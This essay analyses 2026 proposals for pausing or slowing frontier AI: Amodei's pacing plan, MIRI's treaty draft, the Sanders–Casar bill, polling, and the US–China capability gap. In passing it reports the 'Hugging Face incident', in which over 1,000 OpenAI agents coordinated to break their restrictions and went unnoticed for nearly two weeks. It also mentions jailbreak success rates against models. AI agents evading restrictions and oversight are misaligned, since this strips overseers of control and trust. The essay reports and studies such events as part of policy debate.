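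If companies can cheat secretly, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. As Favaro and Clark pointed out, a company that continues while others pause could take the lead, so even one that prefers a joint pause may be tempted to cheat, or may fear that its rivals are. Inspections that reliably catch cheating would remove most of that temptation, which is why company leaders who disagree about much else keep bringing up verification.

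### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in an X post that was viewed 172 million times. He had worked on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, in one of which he claimed that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words to sound sensible in the press.

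If that is right, company heads are more worried than their public statements suggest. The account comes from one former employee and is hard to check, but Hubinger's public reply confirmed that some senior people at Anthropic thought human extinction was a real possibility.

Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons for changing his mind included recursive self-improvement as well as the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability and used it to improve alignment.

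Amodei proposed three steps, which the world need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

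Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and alone. The others depended on its rivals and on governments.

Amodei divided the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

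He argued that under a speed limit, a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage, and AI could become much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles on each side but left both with a deterrent. A country that is ahead when a speed limit begins can still be ahead afterwards, so a limit is easier to accept than a long halt during which others might catch up. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Favaro and Clark had warned three months earlier that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

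The essay also called for Washington to withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took this as evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

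Musk replied to the essay within about an hour, writing "Dario is right". He attached no conditions and did not say which of Amodei's steps SpaceXAI would take. He had signed the March 2023 letter but had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". He called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards, but thought OpenAI did not need to wait to work on safety until there was legislation or an exemption from the antitrust laws that restrict cooperation between competitors. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. By early December he backed limits on AI's capabilities, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

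Hassabis was more guarded. He agreed with the essay's direction but said "the details need working through", and pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. In January he had been willing to support a pause if everyone else paused, so the essay proposed less than he had already accepted in principle.

None of the three endorsed a pause. Amodei had ruled out a halt in the essay they praised, and two of his three steps could go ahead without China. Their agreement is good evidence that the leading American companies would accept a common slowdown, but much weaker evidence about whether they would stop altogether.

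Mok cautioned that the companies' competitive, financial and political interests also influence what their leaders say. A slowdown that applies to everyone hurts a leading company less than slowing down alone, and may protect its lead. Amodei acknowledged this, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it could make the promises more reliable, since companies are more likely to keep an agreement that suits them.

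### "Infeasible and undesirable", and then "we should try"

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on whether other countries would also stop.

He added that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Unlike the June promise, this one does not depend on what other companies do. But it would apply only if Anthropic's leaders gave up a belief on which they founded the company, and he did not say what evidence would persuade them.

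The rest of the essay outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally.

Six days later, on 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join a pause that was "truly global", included China and let each side verify the other's compliance. He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", particularly of keeping one in place for long, but wrote that "we should try". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work.

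Amodei can recommend trying despite such low odds because he would not have Anthropic stop first, so Anthropic would lose little if negotiations failed. This does not resolve his doubts about whether a pause would last once it had begun.

China's foreign ministry responded on 8 December by calling for a global governance framework based on broad consensus, but did not say whether China would join a pause. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) also noted that President Trump had rejected calls for a pause because restrictions would give China an edge.

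### The path Amodei considers more realistic

In the same post, Amodei described a "global slowdown" that he thought more likely than a pause. In his outline, quoted by International Business Times, democracies would slow their own companies through strong regulation. Export controls, a crackdown on distillation and much better security at AI companies would slow China enough to let the democracies do this. China would also slow itself a little, because its Communist Party would see AI as a political threat, much as it had seen the country's technology industry. Finally, the two sides would negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses of AI.

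An example shows why he links regulation at home to export controls. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and both are improving at the same rate. If the Americans cut their rate by a third and China does not, China closes the gap by one month every three months and catches up in a little over two years. If export controls and better security cut China's rate by a third as well, the American lead stays the same. The more these measures slow China, the more the democracies can slow down without losing their lead.

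Most of this plan needs no treaty. The United States can restrict chip sales and regulate its own companies without China's consent and without trusting Chinese assurances. That makes the plan more feasible than a coordinated pause, but it also means the slowdown can go only as far as the controls allow, unless the democracies are prepared to give up some of their lead. If Chinese companies find a way around the controls, the pressure to speed up returns.

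The parts of the plan may also conflict. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that in the September essay Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation but recommended measures to hold China back. A government under tighter export controls might be less willing to negotiate, or might negotiate to have them lifted. Amodei's outline requires only a little negotiated restraint, so it could work despite some ill will, but a later full pause would need much more cooperation from the same government.

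### What companies have done alone

Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some of their own work without waiting for the other. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training and deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and put off pretraining its next model until January. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

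The two-week wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. When a new model is good at AI research, a company has a strong incentive to use it immediately to help build the next one, before anyone has had much time to test how it behaves. The wait gives evaluators a chance to catch a serious fault before the model can pass it on to its successor.

The 14-day wait will probably not slow Anthropic down by much. If the company produced a markedly better model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the cycle. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The wait is more useful as a safety check, and as a rule that other companies could copy, than as a way of controlling the pace of frontier development.

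Amodei thinks such copying is common, and calls it a "Race to the Top". When people turn down other companies' offers and join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He wrote that after a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI quickly promised to admit evaluators, which fits this account, though Altman was responding to a public essay and not to losing recruits.

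The Race to the Top should work best for measures that put a company at little disadvantage, such as admitting evaluators or waiting two weeks. A company that paused for a long time would lose recruits and customers, so its rivals would have less reason to follow. Amodei admitted that the approach works better for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

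## How do pause advocates think an agreement could be reached and kept?

Pause campaigners want governments to impose a long halt, and do not expect companies to follow one another into one. Several groups have drafted a treaty or law for this purpose. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Nate Soares works. It contains a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades, and would leave existing AI in use.

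### What MIRI's draft would ban

Article I commits each country not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so the practical limits in Article IV apply to compute:

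| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Anything between 10²² operations and those limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Anything below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

These limits were already below the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum for a new model. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not train larger ones or change the old ones much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because training methods may become more efficient. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving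 cars and medical technology.

To make the limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who kept one unregistered could train small models without permission but could train a banned model only slowly.

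The restrictions on research in Article VIII are probably the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it within the limit. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a cap on compute would fail without these restrictions.

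Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. That boundary could be hard to maintain, since a cheaper training method discovered while building a medical model may work just as well for a general one. Alignment researchers would also have to make do with existing models, as Nora Belrose warned in the 2023 debate.

### Who would join first, and what would happen to holdouts

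Scher and colleagues propose an agreement started by the United States and China, which would also make up its executive council. Other countries would join over time, and the council could admit some of them as members. The proposal gives the two founding countries control because most frontier development takes place in them, and because a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes.

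The council decides by consensus, so each founder has a veto. That should reassure both governments, but it also weakens enforcement. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's approval, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and the routine monitoring of registered sites, and would presumably treat the other's refusal as a sign of guilt.

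A country that stayed out would have trouble obtaining AI hardware. Members could sell it chips or chip-making equipment only with special permission, which the technical body would normally refuse. Countries that joined could buy chips and run existing AI under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect these incentives, along with American and Chinese influence, to bring in nearly every other state.

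If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII would allow members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The same measures could apply to a member that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues made the threat explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen.

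The threat would be credible against a small country with one large data centre, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and are the countries best placed to build superintelligence. The draft therefore deals better with countries that refuse to join than with a founding member that later backs out.

Abecassis has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition and pointed to former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat. Members of such an alliance do not have to like each other, but each has to believe that the common threat is worse than the threat from its new ally. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said that superintelligence is a worse threat than the other country.

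### When the agreement would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving the problems they set out to solve, and once there were strong controls against misuse. They could also insist on solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Those conditions might attract people who are not worried about extinction, but they could prolong the halt well after researchers had solved alignment.

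A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face military action if it worked on superintelligence. These terms are much harsher than in ordinary treaties, and a government leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reason to ignore them.

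Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up America's lead in AI, hurting the industry and forgoing some of AI's benefits. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They still prefer the agreement to a race, which they expect would concentrate far more power in whoever won.

### Why leaders might agree

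Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares made the case for such a treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, including the builder, whatever the builder's intentions. On this view, nobody can win the race, and a leader who understood this would want to stop it out of self-interest, without having to trust rival governments to be altruistic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty rests on the same premise, that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

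The argument depends heavily on how high the leader thinks the risk is. Suppose a leader values a halt that everyone observes at 60, winning the race to superintelligence at 100, losing it at 10 and catastrophe at 0. If superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, a race that either side is equally likely to win is worth 49.5 on average, so the leader should sign. But secretly breaking the treaty is worth 90 if it guarantees a win, so the leader has good reason to sign and then cheat.

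At a 95% risk, cheating is worth only 5, and a leader who understood that would keep to the treaty even without inspections. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the risk passes 40%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. It may well be enough to get them to sign, but at 10% the treaty would depend on inspectors catching anyone who cheated.

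So advocates who say that leaders would stop if they understood the danger are assuming that understanding it includes accepting a risk estimate close to the advocates' own. Amodei and Musk know the arguments that AI could cause human extinction well, but their estimates are far lower and they build AI anyway. This complicates the idea that only feasibility divides people who agree about the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain also has more reason to think a pause is achievable, because they expect others to reach the same conclusion and lose interest in winning the AI race.

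MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked what legislation would help. This is some evidence that politicians are curious, but asking for proposals commits them to very little.

### All at once or in stages

Advocates disagree about whether to seek a full halt immediately. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start by declaring that neither would be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance before bringing the full treaty into force.

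This route lets governments begin before they are convinced that a halt is necessary. But in the supplement to the book, MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a compromise called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it describes in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Countries would agree now to pause later if AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) found that the risk had become unacceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that this is appealing because many people think an immediate global pause is politically unpalatable when dangerous AI may still be a long way off.

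A sceptic can sign such a treaty expecting that the pause will never start. The weakness, as with a Surgical Pause, is that somebody has to recognise the right moment to start the pause, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can. They also warn that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than controlling it afterwards, when inspectors would have to monitor what every large cluster of chips was running.

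The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause soon, because it does not expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by stopping alone. Its proposed treaty would set up a safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and every member of the United Nations would sign. Universal membership would give the treaty more legitimacy than an agreement run by two superpowers, but one refusal could block it if it had to wait for every signature, whereas MIRI's version could begin with two countries.

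PauseAI would also give other countries a say in what happens after a pause. According to extracts collected by AI for Less Suffering, a large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, for example because they objected to the values its developers had given it. MIRI's draft gives such power to its executive council. A country like India or France might therefore prefer PauseAI's version, while Washington and Beijing would probably prefer MIRI's.

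### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would start with American law. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would make it American policy to seek similar bans abroad, partly through export controls.

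This reverses MIRI's order, because American companies would have to pause whether or not China had agreed to anything. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to this. He replied that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law, but it does not address the objection, which is about what other countries would do in the meantime.

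The bill's definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which requires AI to outperform all humans. The bill covers AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model as good as a person at programming, mathematics and legal research might already qualify.

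Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that a separate clause of the bill goes further, forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and adds that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

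This criticism is hard to answer, based on the wording Reason quotes. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so the sponsors may intend companies to fix existing models instead of destroying them. But a ban on possession would make that difficult unless the law gives companies time to comply. The bill's breadth also matters politically, because it makes a bill about future superintelligence look like a ban on products that many voters use. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans.

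The original bill is unlikely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, said a more measured approach was necessary.

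### How political will might appear

MIRI's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill both need far more political support than they have. The public is already uneasy about AI, and campaigners hope that unease will turn into pressure on governments after some shocking event.

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

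Neither question was about a pause. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want stricter testing, and "somewhat concerned" includes people who seldom think about it. Majorities also support a pause when asked about one directly. PauseAI cites 64–69% support in the United States. In 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% backed a six-month pause, and Rethink Priorities found that 51% backed pausing the development of large-scale AI systems.

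However, support for a pause is a poor guide to how much people care about it. Only 4% of respondents in the Rethink Priorities poll chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Politicians may lose nothing by ignoring a mild preference, even if most voters share it. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept a pause if it delayed new medicines or if China refused to join, and whether the issue would change their vote.

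A shocking event can make people care more about a problem. In 1987, the activist Bill Moyer used the term "trigger events" for widely publicised shocks that suddenly reveal a serious social problem. The Hugging Face incident was a trigger event for Sanders. He and Casar cited the more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had coordinated to break their restrictions, and noted that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios inferred in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that Sanders saw an audience that wanted much more aggressive policy.

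The incident also helped change Amodei's mind, so it influenced both politicians and company heads. But they responded with a bill that has not become law and promises to slow down, and frontier model development continued. Perhaps the response was limited because nobody was hurt. A worse incident might do more, but campaigners can hardly base a plan on one, and an incident severe enough to convince everybody could also be impossible to recover from.

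### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

Advocates often cite two cases in which public opposition curbed a valuable industry. One is genetically modified food in Europe. Opposition grew in nearly every EU country in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease spread to people and dioxin turned up in Belgian chicken feed. Both scandals damaged trust in food safety officials, though neither involved genetically modified crops. Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops.

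The other is nuclear power in Germany, where a single event in another country reversed government policy. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months before the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Less than four months after the accident, parliament voted to close all the reactors, which had recently supplied about a fifth of Germany's electricity. The last three shut down in April 2023. Estimates of the cost range from €18 billion to €250 billion.

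Both cases suggest that a rich democracy will give up a profitable technology if enough voters object, and that the event prompting this can happen abroad or even involve a different technology. But Fukushima had this effect in a country with a strong anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and an earlier law to phase out its reactors. Most other countries with nuclear power kept it. This gives campaigners a reason to build an organisation and draft legislation before anything goes wrong.

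The analogies are much weaker as evidence for a global pause, because neither decision bound anybody else. American and Argentine farmers went on planting modified crops, and European farmers fed their animals imported modified soya. France kept its reactors and China built dozens more. Germany could tolerate this because French reactors did not make Germany's own decision pointless. If advocates are right about superintelligence, one developer that carries on anywhere in the world could make a pause pointless for everyone else.

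Regional opposition did have some influence abroad. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat, largely because North American farmers feared customers in Europe and Japan would refuse to buy it. An American public that turned against frontier AI would have more leverage than European shoppers did, since many of the leading companies are American and the US government can restrict the sale of advanced chips. But that leverage is greatest over companies and allies, and China would still have to decide for itself whether to pause.

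### Advocates who expect a pause and advocates who don't

The more hopeful campaigners think ordinary politics could produce a pause. Most of the public already wants AI to slow down, the heads of the leading companies now say they want the same, and governments have changed course suddenly before. These campaigners think calling a pause unrealistic makes it so, because politicians will not put effort into something everyone tells them is impossible.

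MIRI's researchers are much less hopeful about the near future. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they republished the proposal in conference proceedings that July. They recommend a halt because they consider it the only acceptable response to the danger, and they want the text of an agreement ready in case leaders change their minds.

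The two groups may disagree less about what governments would do once persuaded than about how soon they will be persuaded. Suppose there is a 20% chance that American and Chinese leaders become convinced of the danger in time, an 80% chance that they then reach an agreement, and a 60% chance that it lasts long enough to help. The overall chance is just under 10%, which is within the range that Kokotajlo's team gave for something like Plan A. Somebody with these estimates could think both that leaders who understood the danger would very probably act and that a pause is unlikely.

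Such odds are good enough for someone who thinks catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain. A campaigner who shares Hinton's much lower estimate of the risk also needs to believe that a failed attempt would do little harm. That depends mainly on whether careful developers have to stop before the others do.

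## Would a one-sided pause hand the lead to China or to less careful companies?

The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that somebody worse would take the lead. It rests on four premises:

1. Rivals would keep building if a careful developer stopped.
2. They are close enough behind to overtake it.
3. They would take less care, or would misuse the lead.
4. Having a careful developer in front lowers the total risk.

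Who the rivals are depends on who pauses. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google would overtake it long before any Chinese company could. If the US government made every American company pause, nearly all the serious rivals would be Chinese.

The fullest statement of the case about China is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models, and American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper argues for tighter controls and does not discuss a pause, but its reasons for maintaining an American lead would also count against a one-sided pause that gave up that lead.

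Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do much of that work. A government with the best models could also deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Finally, Anthropic expects a close race to make AI less safe, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

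### Would China carry on?

A one-sided pause would probably hand the lead to China or to less careful companies. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China were racing to develop more powerful models while voicing concern about them. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond if American companies stopped, since they never have, but Chinese companies would still have customers to serve and American products to catch up with.

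America and China may not be racing towards the same thing, however. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". For about ten years, while it builds up its chip industry, China would accept models a year or two behind America's and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. Alexander infers that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, because they would worry more about the delay if they did.

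If he is right, Chinese companies would keep improving their models during an American pause, but would not necessarily rush to build superintelligence. The pause could change that. If the Chinese government saw the United States stop just short of superintelligence, it might conclude that the technology was dangerous, or that China could now build it first.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

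Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

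A lag measured in months can shrink because the leader is accelerating, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean the follower is catching up rapidly. The lag is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, and a faster leader covers the same distance in less time. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, roughly the average pace since late 2024, eight points would have been a lag of nearly seven months.

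By other measures, the countries are almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%, the lowest on record. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up, because the last few points on a test can be much harder to gain than the first.

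The latest figures favour the United States much more. On 8 December, American models filled the top ten places in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points.

Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and to complex tasks for AI agents, and Chinese models do worse on both. But new American models then widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one point. Private questions are also a better test, since developers can't train their models on them. A month is too short to establish a trend, but the claim that China has practically caught up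 looks wrong.

The difference in computing power is larger still. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia produces, falling to 2% in 2027. Huxiu reports an estimate that OpenAI alone has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. These figures somewhat overstate China's disadvantage, because its companies also use American chips. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but ten times as much if it continued.

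Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. But Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, so something besides their own compute has probably helped them keep up.

### If followers copy leaders

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, and have evaded chip controls by smuggling chips in and renting others in foreign data centres. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

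Recent events support this explanation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. Its rival Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. A US rule restricting that access took effect on 19 November. A week later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the potential gap at up to nine months.

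If followers depend on copying, they slow down when the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. The Substack essay *America First* also suggests that open models elsewhere would probably slow if American companies did, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

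China's dependence on copying American models makes it harder for China to build a large lead during a one-sided pause, but does little to stop it from catching up. Suppose China is seven months behind, and half of its progress comes from American models. If American companies stop, Chinese companies can keep copying existing models at full speed and catch up after seven months. Their progress then falls by half because they have nothing left to copy. At the end of a 12-month pause, they would be two and a half months ahead, instead of the five they would have gained at full speed.

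Preventing distillation would do more, so Amodei wants a crackdown on it to accompany a slowdown. If Chinese progress slowed by half as soon as the pause began, the Americans would still be a month ahead after a year.

Stolen weights are a bigger problem, because a thief immediately gets a finished model. If Chinese spies can steal the weights of each new American model, racing ahead doesn't preserve much of a lead, and it gives them a better model to steal. Safety rules may also help the United States protect its weights. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, requires large developers to report how they protect their unreleased weights, and Alexander notes that measures to stop an AI from escaping a data centre also help keep spies out.

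### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese companies take less care. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any results from safety tests, and none had published any on whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When US government testers used a common method of getting around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

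These results are about misuse and don't show how likely a Chinese company is to lose control of a very capable model. The most serious known incident of AI agents breaking out of a test happened at OpenAI. Chinese companies may well be less careful about preventing loss of control too, but there is much less evidence for that.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a Chinese lead would have the consequences Anthropic describes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he challenges seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, beginning with its timetable. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026–2027, and in the paper Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding complains that people have been calling such systems two years away since he entered the field in 2017.

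This is a fair complaint about past forecasts, but capabilities have improved a lot since he made it. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. One of Ding's readers objected that he had barely considered recursive self-improvement.

Ding's objection about how quickly countries can use AI is stronger. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up their AI agents' poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the agents. An army would have to adjust far more. Ding also disputes that China would be better than America at adopting AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

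A model that can hack is an exception, because its owner can use it almost at once. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for those bugs to exploit them. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding finds some validity in this argument, since Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities. But he considers the rules ambiguous and is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

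Ding also rejects the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. The internet did not make China democratic, and he sees little reason to think Chinese AI would make other countries authoritarian. The American and Chinese industries are also connected, since the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model. Anthropic could reply that it is also worried about people who already live under authoritarian governments, and about military power. An AI that replaced soldiers and police would affect both more directly than the internet did.

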